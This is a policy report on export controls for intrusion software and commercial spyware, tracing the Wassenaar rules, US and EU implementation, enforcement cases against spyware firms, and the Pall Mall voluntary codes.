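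The control server is the simplest case because it both operates and communicates with intrusion software, receiving data from the implants and letting the customer manage them. FinFisher called its version FinSpy Master, and Hacking Team called theirs RCS Server. The exemption for retail products did not help either company, because both said they sold only to governments. Their customers also needed substantial support, and FinFisher charged up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for it.

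The implant meets the definition because it hides from antivirus products and extracts data, but no entry covers it. A government could still stop the sale by refusing a licence for the server, without which the implant is of little use to a police force.

The two could be hard to separate in practice. Writers at Just Security, an American law and policy forum, asked whether the code that installs a rootkit (malware designed to hide itself) is a delivery tool or part of the rootkit. Exporting that code requires a licence only if it is a delivery tool.

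Many penetration-testing products can fit 4.D.4 closely because they both deliver intrusion software and control it afterwards. Metasploit, a widely used example, was exempt because it is open source. A firm that sold a similar product only to vetted security professionals could not rely on the retail exemption, so it was more likely to need a licence than a firm that sold to anyone, even if it restricted sales to prevent misuse.

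Privacy International could not tell whether large developers of such products would need licences. Hinck recounts that the US Commerce Department later said they would. Anderson thought governments could exempt products with a legitimate use in improving security. But the entry does not mention legitimate use, and it is not always clear from the code. FinFisher, for example, built one of its tools from BackTrack, an open-source program for security audits.

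Experts disagreed most about whether an exploit counts as intrusion software. An exploit that breaks out of a sandbox and then runs the researcher's instructions appears to meet both conditions of the definition, but Anderson maintains that an exploit on its own is not intrusion software. Either way, it would normally need no licence, because the entries do not cover intrusion software itself. The negotiators also told Privacy International that they had not meant to control zero-day exploits.

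The researcher's explanation of how the exploit works, however, could include instructions for defeating the sandbox, and these could count as technology for developing intrusion software, which 4.E.1.c covers. Hinck reads that entry as covering proof-of-concept exploits too. Publishing the material would make it exempt, but researchers often report a flaw privately first, so that the software maker can fix it before attackers find out. Basic scientific research was also exempt, but not work aimed mainly at a practical goal, such as getting a particular flaw fixed. A researcher who warned a foreign company about a flaw in its product might therefore have needed an export licence, and this became one of the main objections to the rules.

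## Why were the Wassenaar rules contested, and what did the revisions change?

The 2013 wording caused a political dispute in 2015, when the United States, which had agreed to it, tried to write it into American law. Security companies objected so strongly that the government abandoned its draft and renegotiated the wording with the other members. The members agreed on narrower wording in December 2017, and American exporters first had to comply with it in March 2022.

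### The 2015 US proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, published its draft on 20 May 2015 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). BIS normally issues Wassenaar changes as final rules, but this time it asked for public comments first. In *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, Wolf (2016), the assistant secretary in charge of export rules, told Congress that BIS did this because officials had become worried while drafting the rules. They feared that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could seriously harm the cyber defences of both the government and private companies.

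The draft copied the Wassenaar definition and entries but applied them more strictly. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. The United States often softens such requirements with licence exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying for a licence. BIS withdrew nearly all of them for these items, leaving mainly one for exports to or on behalf of the US government. It also removed the exception for mass-market software. Wassenaar's rules exempt such software, so a penetration-testing product on general sale would have needed an American licence that the Wassenaar text did not require.

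BIS also said it would look favourably on applications to export to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to established commercial partners in certain allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would decide other applications individually and consider human rights, which the Wassenaar entries do not mention. If an item had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities", BIS would normally refuse the licence, although the Wassenaar negotiators had reportedly not meant to control zero-day exploits. Applicants would also have had to hand over the relevant source code on request.

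BIS pointed out that encryption rules already covered many of these products, and it planned to issue broad licences to make up for the lost exceptions. But it admitted that it did not know what impact the rule would have.

BIS immediately received questions and published 32 answers. The answers provoked further objections, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*. Hinck recounts that, according to BIS, potentially any exploit would need a licence if someone sent it abroad or shared it with a foreign national. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that the answers created more confusion than they resolved.

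BIS received 264 comments, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Some commenters supported the aim and suggested narrower definitions or new licence exceptions. Others thought no government could apply the Wassenaar text without seriously harming security. In December, more than 120 members of Congress from both parties wrote to the national security adviser with similar concerns.

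### The definition described techniques

The most basic objection was that the drafters had defined intrusion software by programming techniques that attackers happen to use. The computer scientists Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) made this argument in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*, before the American draft appeared. They noted that much ordinary software changes the "standard execution path" of other programs. Microsoft's Detours library does this to let programmers monitor software or patch it while it runs. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself by altering the execution path of Windows.

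These examples are weaker than they look, because the definition also required that the software be designed to avoid detection or defeat protections, and it is not obvious that Detours was. Penetration-testing tools are a better example. As Wolf summarised the comments, testers need software that hides, defeats protections, extracts data and runs externally supplied instructions, because they are imitating attackers who use such software. Testers also write new exploits during a test to find out how serious a weakness is.

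The commenters also listed defensive products that might fall under the controls on software for operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software. Recovery tools interact with malware to regain control of infected machines, and research tools may run malware to study it. Some patching products bypass protections and change how other programs execute.

Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends data out of a computer without the informed permission of the data's creator, a user or an administrator. This definition suits spyware well, since spyware is useless to police unless it sends them data. But it would not cover malware that only destroys files, and a licensing officer would still have to judge, before a sale, whether the people whose data would be collected would give permission.

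### The technology control covered vulnerability reports

Commenters worried most about entry 4.E.1.c, which covered technology for developing intrusion software. At a joint hearing of two congressional subcommittees in January 2016, Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware described how the entry could affect a routine vulnerability report (House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2016).

A researcher in Poland, working for a Dutch company, found a flaw in a VMware product. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the programmers who wrote the patch were in India. VMware's engineers often rely on sample exploit code to understand a flaw quickly. By Mulholland's count, this one report would have required licences from Poland to the Netherlands, from both countries to the United States, and from the United States to Canada, as well as several within the United States.

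Mulholland predicted that small research firms would not go to this trouble and would stop reporting flaws, or that the information would end up on the underground market. Wolf, summarizing the comments, added that many people who find flaws are self-taught and unknown to the company until they make contact. The company then has to discuss with them exactly how an attacker could use the flaw, and 4.E.1.c could cover that kind of know-how.

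Bratus and colleagues had anticipated the reply that the negotiators left malware and exploits uncontrolled so that researchers could share them. They argued that researchers no longer make progress mainly by swapping samples, and instead exchange methods and automated tools, including programs that generate exploits to show which flaws most need fixing. The controls on "generation" covered those programs.

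### Licensing was slower than incident response

Attackers do not apply for licences, so any delay falls on defenders. Cristin Flynn Goodwin, Microsoft's witness at the House of Representatives hearing, gave the example of a German infrastructure operator that suspects an intrusion and calls in an American security firm. If the firm needs a licence to use its tools in Germany, the intruder may stay in the network for weeks or months while the application is pending.

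The security company Symantec, which wanted the rule withdrawn, held fewer than a dozen relevant licences. It estimated that it would need at least 1,000 more and that each application would take an average of six months to prepare. The broad licences BIS had in mind would have reduced that number, but a licence issued in advance is less helpful when a company does not yet know who will report the next flaw or which customer will be attacked.

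Part of the government shared this concern. Phyllis Schneck of the Department of Homeland Security recalled Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software. Her department had learned of it from another government and passed the warning on through a network of more than 300 response teams worldwide. She called for re-examining the proposed rule's merits.

### Rules on foreign nationals reached inside companies

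Under American export law, if an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign national, the conversation counts as an export to the colleague's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

Security teams often include people of many nationalities. A global team took turns staffing VMware's address for vulnerability reports, and half the team were outside the United States or were not American. Mulholland told Congress that team members would have needed licences to share information across cubicle walls. Because location mattered as well as nationality, Symantec would have needed a licence to discuss much of its research with an American citizen working at one of its foreign centres.

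The deemed-export rule is American and does not appear in the Wassenaar text, so the other members could not repeal it. They could only reduce the amount of technology it covered.

### How the drafters and human rights groups replied

Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation at Wassenaar, told the hearing that the negotiators had meant to control purpose-built software suites used to take or alter data on a system without the owner's knowledge. The delegation thought the text covered only these suites and was surprised by the industry's reaction.

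Wolf said the negotiators had in mind the products of Hacking Team, Gamma (the maker of FinFisher) and Vupen. Vupen is a puzzling example because the French company was known for selling zero-day exploits. Either some governments did want to control exploits, or they expected to reach Vupen through the tools around them. The negotiators agreed on the wording but may have had different targets in mind.

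Vann Van Diepen of the State Department conceded that the American draft had "missed the mark" but defended the Wassenaar text. The intrusion software entries were in the least sensitive part of the list, which gave each government considerable freedom in how it applied them.

Some human rights groups had campaigned for controls on spyware, and Privacy International had published the negotiators' assurances to researchers. But when BIS released its draft, civil society groups opposed it alongside the companies. One of their concerns, as a subcommittee chairman summarised it, was that in some cases it would be almost impossible to communicate about vulnerabilities.

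The two positions are compatible, since a government can license spyware suites without removing the exemptions that protect researchers. But the assurances depended on what the negotiators had intended, which was a weakness because a company's lawyers have to advise on what a rule actually covers. Wolf acknowledged that the cybersecurity community understood the terms differently from the export officials who had chosen them.

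### Did the controls actually discourage research?

By January 2016, most other members had applied the 2013 text for more than a year, "without apparent controversy" according to Van Diepen. Nobody at the hearing described a collapse of security research in Europe or Japan.

VMware's own evidence supports the same conclusion. More than half of the vulnerabilities reported to it in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries. Mulholland maintained that most of these reports would have required an export licence, but VMware still received them. The European Union had already adopted the controls, so the researcher in Poland was subject to them. Mulholland did not say whether the researcher had applied for a licence. Researchers may have ignored the rule, or European authorities may not have thought it covered such reports.

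There is some evidence of a chilling effect. Symantec told Congress that it was holding back a product already released in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do next. It blamed countries' very different interpretations of the same wording. Symantec also said that other American companies, which it did not name, were withdrawing from international research on their lawyers' advice. Symantec opposed the rule, but its first claim is specific enough to take seriously, although it concerns a delay rather than abandoned research.

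The controls also applied in Israel, where they were disputed too. In early 2016, Israel tried to define intrusion software more rigorously. Within months, according to Hinck, it changed course and substantially reduced its licensing requirements.

On this evidence, the companies exaggerated what the Wassenaar text alone would do. Their fears about the American draft were more reasonable, because it would have removed exemptions that the Wassenaar text provided, and its rules on foreign nationals would have made the effects worse. The lack of controversy in other member states does not settle whether the 2013 text was well drafted, since their governments may have interpreted it narrowly and seldom enforced it.

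### The failed talks of 2016 and the agreement of 2017

On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to thirteen industry groups that the United States had proposed eliminating the control on technology for developing intrusion software (quoted in Maurer, 2016). For the controls on equipment and software, she promised only to continue discussing their "serious scope and implementation issues". She warned that she could not predict the outcome because all 41 Wassenaar members had to approve any change (quoted in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2016).

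Representative Jim Langevin, a leading critic of the draft, welcomed the letter. Alston & Bird's *Administration to Seek to Renegotiate Controversial Cybersecurity Export Control* quotes his view that any reading of the plain language would cover many important security products. If he was right, BIS could not have solved the problem by rewriting its own rule.

The American delegation brought technical experts from the security industry to the negotiations, but in December 2016 it failed to persuade the other 40 members to accept narrower wording. There is no public account of who objected or why. The other governments had less reason to hurry, since most had already adopted the text and faced no comparable protest at home.

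The change of administration in January 2017 could have ended the effort. BSA (2017), a software industry association, reported that in February Senator Ron Wyden and seven House members, from both parties, urged the new national security adviser, Michael Flynn, to continue it. The US delegation tried again, and in December 2017 the Wassenaar members agreed on a revised text.

It took four years to correct wording that even its American supporters considered flawed in practice. An agreement on AI systems would need a faster way to make corrections, since developers of open-weight models have been matching the leading models' hacking ability within months.

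### What the 2017 wording changed

The members kept the definition of intrusion software. They narrowed the controls around it and added exemptions.

| Part of the text | 2013 wording | 2017 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled equipment and software (4.A.5 and 4.D.4) | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For the "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software |
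| Software updates (4.D.4) | No exclusion | Excludes software limited to providing updates that the system's owner or administrator authorises, unless the result is intrusion software or software that 4.D.4 controls |
| Technology (4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c) | No exemption for security work | Exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |
| Definition of intrusion software | Based on evading detection or defeating protections | Unchanged |

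The phrase "command and control" replaced both "operation" and "communication with", which helped the makers of defensive products. A recovery tool may communicate with malware, and a research tool may run it, but neither is designed to direct it for an attacker, whereas the control server in a spyware suite clearly is. Commercial penetration-testing products still risked falling under the export controls because many of them also direct the software they deliver, and programs that generate exploits could still fall under "generation".

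The update exclusion addressed the objection about patches. It also made the owner's permission part of the test, although permission is not part of the definition of intrusion software. The exclusion covers a normal updater, which installs ordinary software with the owner's agreement, but not a device that disguises spyware as an update, because the owner has not authorised the spyware and the result is intrusion software.

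The exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response addressed the companies' greatest concern, the technology control. *Information Security Controls* (2021), published in the Federal Register, gives the American definitions. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. The report from Poland would therefore be exempt at each stage on its way to VMware's programmers.

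Whether information is exempt depends on who receives it and why. A researcher can send VMware an explanation of how an exploit works, but may need a licence to send the same explanation to a foreign broker who sells exploits to intelligence agencies. The revised text comes closer to distinguishing help from harm than the 2013 text did. It also relies on exporters to be honest, and the members added a note that governments could still check compliance.

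The exemptions removed only some of the licensing delays. They cover information but not software, so an incident response team could explain an attack to a foreign client at once but might need a licence to send a controlled tool. An American company could also discuss a flaw with any colleague involved in fixing it, including foreign nationals, but the rule on deemed exports still applied to other controlled technology.

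The revisions did not resolve the objection to the definition itself. Hinck noted soon after the agreement that it was unclear how the new wording would help legitimate tools made for purposes other than vulnerability disclosure or incident response. It is similarly unclear how it would help two researchers who compare attack techniques without a particular flaw to fix.

### The US rule of October 2021

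BIS took almost four more years to write the revised controls into American law. Its interim rule of October 2021 adopted the Wassenaar wording and added a licence exception that the 2015 draft lacked, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The rule took effect on 7 March 2022 after one postponement, and BIS published a final version in May.

ACE lets companies send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. It excludes the few countries under the strictest American controls, such as Cuba and Iran. For a larger group of countries that cause Washington particular concern, including China and Russia, the conditions depend on the recipient:

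- A government body normally needs a licence to receive the items, as does anyone acting on its behalf. This also applies to the governments of some friendlier places, such as Israel and Taiwan, though their national incident response teams can receive items for security work.
- Private companies in China, Russia and certain other countries also normally need one, but banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies do not.
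- The restriction on private companies does not apply to vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

An American firm could therefore send a penetration-testing product to a bank in China without a licence, but would need one to send it to an ordinary Chinese software company, unless the purpose was to respond to an incident or resolve a vulnerability.

Whatever the destination, an exporter also cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator. A penetration tester has that authorisation. A police force that installs spyware on a suspect's phone normally does not, so the seller would need a licence even if the buyer were a close ally.

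This condition had a loophole. Some hacking tools contain encryption, and an exporter might have added encryption to a product to use a different licence exception that lacked the condition. In May 2022 BIS added the condition to that exception for several kinds of security tool.

ACE largely resolved the dispute over foreign nationals. It permits most deemed exports, except to nationals of the most restricted countries, to certain people acting for governments, or where the exporter has reason to expect unauthorised use. A company in California could again discuss its research with most of its foreign employees. But ACE is part of American law, and other Wassenaar members did not have to offer anything similar.

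The new rule drew 12 comments, compared with 264 in 2015, which suggests that the revisions had met most of the industry's objections. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) still warned that ACE depended so heavily on the facts of each transaction that it would be useful for only a narrow subset of exports. But BIS's final rule, in the Federal Register (2022), estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year of newly controlled items would qualify for ACE and only 50 would need a licence.

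BIS expected exporters to file 170 new licence applications a year, including those for products that older entries already covered, at a total cost of $2,520. It had to work from general trade statistics because nobody had recorded exports of the controlled items separately. One commenter called the cost a gross underestimate but offered no alternative figure. The cost does look too low, since it allows half an hour to fill in each form and nothing for the legal work of deciding whether a form is necessary.

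Other commenters argued that the definitions of disclosure and incident response were still too narrow, because researchers also share information to prevent future attacks. BIS replied that much of this information, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics, was not subject to the control. It promised to explain this in published guidance and did not change the definitions.

One company objected to the rule on people who act for foreign governments. It feared that businesses would have to investigate researchers' government ties before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation with "bug bounty hunters", independent researchers whom companies pay to report flaws. BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check for such ties, but kept the requirement. Without it, a government could have obtained the same tools through a contractor.

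## Have export controls and voluntary codes slowed the spread of hacking tools?

Governments have used export controls to block individual sales of spyware, and American blacklists and sanctions have hurt some of the companies that make it. There is no sign that these measures have reduced the number of countries buying hacking tools. In 2025 and 2026 some governments adopted two voluntary codes meant to make buyers and sellers more careful, but there is little evidence so far that either has changed their behaviour.

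### European licensing figures

Most governments publish little about the surveillance exports they license, but the European Union publishes totals for its members. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), collects the totals for 2015 to 2022. The European Commission has since reported on 2023 and 2024. The figures cover systems for intrusion software, such as the control servers in spyware suites, along with other surveillance products. In most years, more than half the licences were for equipment that intercepts mobile phones.

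| Year | Licences for intrusion software systems | Licences for all listed surveillance products | Refusals for all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25 | 139 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 192 | 34 |
| 2019 | 8 | 44 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 37 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 115 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 (applications) | 288 (applications) | 37 |
| 2023 | – | 330 | 20 |
| 2024 | – | 293 | 13 |

The table omits 2015 and 2018, which have no refusal figures. In 2017, the only year with refusals for each type of product, EU governments granted 16 licences for intrusion software systems and refused 13, nearly half of the applications they decided. They refused about one in nine for mobile interception equipment.

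Across all products, governments refused more applications than they granted in 2019, but in 2024 they refused only about 4% of applications. They may have become more lenient, or exporters may have stopped applying to sell to buyers whom officials would reject. The EU also added products to its list during this period, and reporting is patchy, with only 14 of the 27 members supplying data for 2022. The fall in the refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy. The figures also don't show whether rejected buyers found another supplier.

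Some products may escape licensing. At least 15 companies in the EU make digital forensics tools, which extract data from phones and computers that police have seized, yet exporters filed only two licence applications for such tools in 2021 and 2022. Bromley and Maletta suggest that companies may be selling versions that fall below the control list's technical thresholds. If so, the tools can do much the same job without counting as controlled items.

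### Hacking Team, FinFisher and NSO Group

The histories of three spyware companies, beginning with Italy's Hacking Team, show more directly what licensing can do. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) recounts the organisation's 2014 finding that Ethiopia had used spyware from Hacking Team and FinFisher against journalists and opposition members living abroad. Italy nevertheless gave Hacking Team a general licence in 2015, which let it sell to dozens of countries without separate approval. That July, intruders published the company's internal files, exposing its customers. Italy withdrew the general licence in 2016, after which Hacking Team needed permission for each sale outside the EU.

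A new owner took over Hacking Team in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky traced spyware used against targets in Russia and Belarus to Memento Labs. Losing its export licence made it harder for Hacking Team to sell abroad, but the business continued to make spyware under its new name.

In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence services without an export licence. The alleged sale dated from 2015, about eight years before the charges. The company had already become insolvent in 2022, after prosecutors moved to seize its money.

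Export law made the prosecutors' task simpler, because they only had to show that the managers had exported a controlled product without permission. The French case against Amesys, which had supplied Libya, is harder to prove. In 2021 a Paris court indicted four executives for complicity in torture, a charge that requires a link between the company's product and what the police did to their victims. The executives deny the charges, and Human Rights Watch reported in May 2026 that the case was still open.

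Israel's defence ministry licenses exports of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. In July 2021, an international group of news organisations revealed that customers had used Pegasus against dozens of journalists and human rights activists despite the licensing. The New York Times later reported that Israeli governments had used access to Pegasus to win diplomatic support. After the United States blacklisted NSO in November 2021, Israel reportedly cut the list of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37.

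Existing law already let Israeli officials refuse export licences, and they began to use this power more strictly when approving sales became more politically damaging. A licensing system lets a government stop a sale, but the government may prefer the revenue or the diplomatic favour.

### The EU's 2021 regulation

The EU rewrote its rules on dual-use exports in 2021, partly in response to spyware scandals. The new regulation covers "cyber-surveillance items", which it defines as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. Exporters need a licence for any such product on the EU's control list, and a "catch-all" clause can require one for unlisted products.

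The clause applies if the buyer may intend to use the product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. A government can tell an exporter that it needs a licence. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must report it, and the government then decides whether to require a licence. Because the clause depends on the buyer's likely use of a product, rather than mostly on technical features as the Wassenaar entries do, it can cover new products that no control list describes yet.

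SIPRI describes the use of the clause as limited. Bromley and Maletta found no reports of a government using it to demand a licence, or of a company coming forward. The regulation also lets members extend the licence requirement to unlisted products, individually or by agreement. By October 2024, only five had made individual extensions, and the members had never agreed on a joint one.

For buyers such as armies and police forces, the regulation requires members to consider the same risks as for arms exports. Since April 2025, the arms rules have required governments to refuse a licence where there is a clear risk that the product might "facilitate" repression, as well as where the buyer might use it to commit repression directly. The change is relevant to spyware because police may use it to find a dissident whom they then arrest or torture.

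Human Rights Watch tested the regulation by sending freedom of information requests to all 27 EU members. It found exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. Both destinations have well-documented records of abuse. It concluded that European exports had probably contributed to abuses, although an export record cannot show how a buyer used the product. Some governments withheld data, citing trade secrets or national security. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the Intellexa group to export Predator spyware to Madagascar.

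Under the regulation, companies need no licence to send spyware from one EU member state to another, although they do for some powerful encryption products. In 2023 a European Parliament inquiry found that some EU governments had used spyware against critics and opponents for purely political purposes.

### How companies moved between jurisdictions

A company can try to escape export controls by moving work to a country that does not apply them. After the 2013 Wassenaar controls, FinFisher reportedly moved its spyware work to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. But other companies stayed. One European maker of network surveillance systems told researchers that being subject to controls can bring political and economic support from its government.

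Intellexa instead spread its operations across several countries. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes it as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. When the United States blacklisted the group in 2023, it named companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. A group with this structure may be able to choose which subsidiary makes a sale, and so which government decides on the licence. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, maps 435 connected entities in the wider market across 42 countries, including investors and individuals as well as spyware makers.

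Few known spyware makers have left the countries that apply the controls. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 such companies active in August 2025. Two were in China, and the rest were in countries that belong to Wassenaar or the EU, or that have copied one of their control lists. The survey probably missed some companies in China and Russia, where information is scarcer, but the largest groups it found, with 11 companies in Israel, 9 in Italy and 5 in India, all operate under the controls. A company that wants more freedom to sell can get it in a country that has controls but grants licences readily.

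A company can also keep spyware on a cloud server and let a foreign customer operate it from there, without exporting a product in the usual sense. According to the trade publication WorldECR (2025), SIPRI found that governments disagree about how their export rules apply to such services. Hackers for hire create a similar problem if they break into an account and send the client only the stolen emails. Many AI companies also sell access to models on their own servers, so governments would have to settle the same question if they controlled exports of AI models.

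### Can Wassenaar still adopt new controls?

As a member, Russia can block any new Wassenaar control, but for years the group still agreed to control surveillance products. Besides the 2013 controls, it added controls on mobile interception equipment in 2012 and on digital forensics tools and police monitoring software in 2019.

Members have reportedly found it harder to agree since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, especially on emerging technologies. The group still issued an updated control list in December 2024, so it can in principle adopt a new control, but Bromley and Maletta doubt that it can lead on surveillance controls in present conditions. A control on AI systems would be particularly difficult because Russia could block it and China, a leading developer of open-weight models, is not a member.

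Other governments can add export controls without waiting for Russia. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) explains that the Wassenaar list is a minimum to which each member can add. Germany and Spain, for example, restrict exports of systems that store communications data for the authorities, although Wassenaar does not list them. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed common EU controls on products whose listing "certain members" had blocked in the international groups. In September 2025 it added such products to the EU list for the first time.

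At least 22 countries outside both Wassenaar and the EU apply one of the two control lists, and most of those use the EU's. A control that the EU adopts alone could therefore spread to other countries without Russia's consent. But exporters in countries that had not adopted it, including Wassenaar members, could keep selling the product.

### American blacklists and sanctions

The United States has acted against particular companies as well as types of product. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO Group on its Entity List, along with another Israeli company, Candiru, and one company each from Russia and Singapore. American suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The listing was meant to restrict what NSO could obtain from the United States, whereas Israel's licences govern what NSO can sell. The department added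 four companies connected with Intellexa in July 2023.

In 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa, citing the use of its spyware against American citizens and officials. The State Department also introduced visa restrictions for people who misuse commercial spyware or profit from its misuse. President Biden had already signed an executive order in March 2023 barring federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed significant security risks to the United States or significant risks of improper use by foreign governments.

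According to Bromley and Maletta, observers widely credit the American measures with a significant effect on the companies they targeted. NSO's efforts to get off the list support this view. But other causes are hard to rule out, because NSO also faced the revelations of 2021, Israel's shorter list of approved destinations and a lawsuit in which an American judge held it liable for hacking 1,400 WhatsApp users' devices. Harm to one company also doesn't prove that governments bought less spyware, since its customers may have switched to a competitor.

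Since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States appears to have kept most of its measures against commercial spyware but applied them less consistently. In May 2025 the administration reportedly refused to take NSO off the Entity List and kept the limits on government purchases. But that August, the US immigration enforcement agency revived a contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel. The Biden administration had put the contract on hold. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people whom it had linked to Intellexa. The administration has still supported the international codes, including new guidelines for companies in November 2026.

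SIPRI has called export controls the most effective response so far to the spread of surveillance tools. The cases support a limited version of that claim, which is that controls and sanctions can block a sale, give prosecutors a charge to bring, or cut a company off from suppliers. The voluntary codes cannot do these things.

### The Pall Mall code for governments

In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The talks concern "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", meaning hacking tools and services for sale, such as spyware, exploits and hackers for hire. The Pall Mall Process (2025) published a Code of Practice for States in April 2025, and 27 governments now support it, including Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Ghana.

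The Code is voluntary and non-binding. Its supporters commit to steps such as these:

- When deciding on export licences, they should consider the risk of repression and serious human rights abuses, and should approve sales only to a specific user for a defined lawful purpose.
- They should look for ways to impose costs on people who carry out or profit from abuse, such as prosecutions, financial restrictions and travel bans.
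- They should explore excluding irresponsible companies from government contracts.
- They should set rules for their own agencies' use of the tools, record who authorises each use, and have an independent body review it.
- They should help victims obtain redress.

Many of the listed practices begin with the words "Exploring opportunities", and some apply only "where appropriate", so a government could comply with several of them by discussing possible measures without adopting any.

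The Code accepts that governments may use hacking tools for national security, defence, cybersecurity and the investigation of serious crime. It does not ban purchases of high-risk spyware or require governments to tell software makers about the zero-days they buy, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Next phase of Pall Mall Process begins on governance of hacking tools* points out. Bromley and Brockmann add that the Code does not define the tools it covers.

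The Code also leaves out tools that governments develop themselves. *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Paulus, 2025) criticises this omission and the exclusion of non-commercial tools such as the free version of Metasploit. A free open-weight AI model would probably be excluded as non-commercial too, even if it could carry out an intrusion. In the text, the Code's supporters say they expect AI to make intrusion tools more widely available and harder to regulate, but they make no specific commitment about it.

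Important supplier countries have stayed out. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, lists Israel and India among the absentees, and Paulus adds Spain, Cyprus and the United Arab Emirates. The organisers deliberately began with a small group of like-minded governments because larger diplomatic initiatives had produced few results. That made agreement easier, but most known spyware makers are in countries that do not support the Code. Of the 43 that Bromley and Maletta count, 15 are in countries that support it and 16 are in Israel and India.

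### The November 2026 guidelines for companies

On 11 November 2026, governments in the Pall Mall Process adopted guidelines for businesses that develop, sell or finance hacking tools. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 43 countries attended the conference but only 14 governments endorsed the text. The 14 included Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. At least 13 supporters of the earlier Code did not endorse the guidelines, and there is no public explanation why.

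Under the guidelines, companies should check who their customers are, build in technical safeguards, watch for misuse and report it. They should stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. They should also "consider" remedies for victims. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that the guidelines also recommend obeying export controls and tracking who can use the tools. Campaigners had wanted mandatory "kill switches", which would let a seller disable spyware after a sale, but the final text did not require them.

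The French foreign ministry said the guidelines do not question uses that states consider legitimate for national security, defence, cybersecurity or fighting organised crime. This exemption covers most of the reasons a government would give for buying spyware. It also lets the buying government decide which uses are legitimate, although many of the best-documented abuses involved governments that claimed to be fighting crime or terrorism.

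Neither text contains penalties. The organisers expect governments, which buy the tools and license their export, to put pressure on companies. A government could, for example, refuse contracts to a company that does not vet its customers. The guidelines would have consequences only where a government wrote them into its purchasing or licensing rules.

Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Starks that countries are taking national steps but have no clear way to report or track them. Britain and France hold quarterly workshops for the Code's supporters and say they intend to measure its effects. Paulus doubts that many governments will agree to be held to account, because those with smaller armies and intelligence agencies regard the hacking tools they buy as important to their security.

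Early evidence of the Code's effect is discouraging. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), an assessment by a group of technology companies, cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence of changed behaviour among the Code's supporters. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of the supporting countries, including the United States, France and Italy. Their presence does not breach the Code, which was not meant to abolish the industry, and one year is a short time to change national laws. A better test would be whether supporters have refused licences or contracts they would previously have approved, but no published data allow that comparison.

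*From Pegasus to Pall Mall*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, finds that countries that support the Code are more likely than others to have strong oversight of government surveillance. But most had that oversight before they joined. Countries that already restrain their security services find such a code easier to accept, so their better record is not evidence that the Code caused it.

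### What the number of buyers can show

According to Panagiotopoulos, British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools or services. In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that more than 80 countries had bought such tools over the previous decade. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, about twenty more countries bought these tools, or were found to have bought them, while governments were tightening export controls and launching the Pall Mall Process.

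The estimate is good evidence that these measures have not kept the tools within a small group of states, but much weaker evidence about whether they slowed the spread. A country that bought spyware once and then stopped still counts, so the total cannot fall. The total also does not distinguish a police force with a few licences from an intelligence service that hacks thousands of phones, or lawful use from abuse. Intelligence agencies may also have become better at detecting purchases, which would raise the total.

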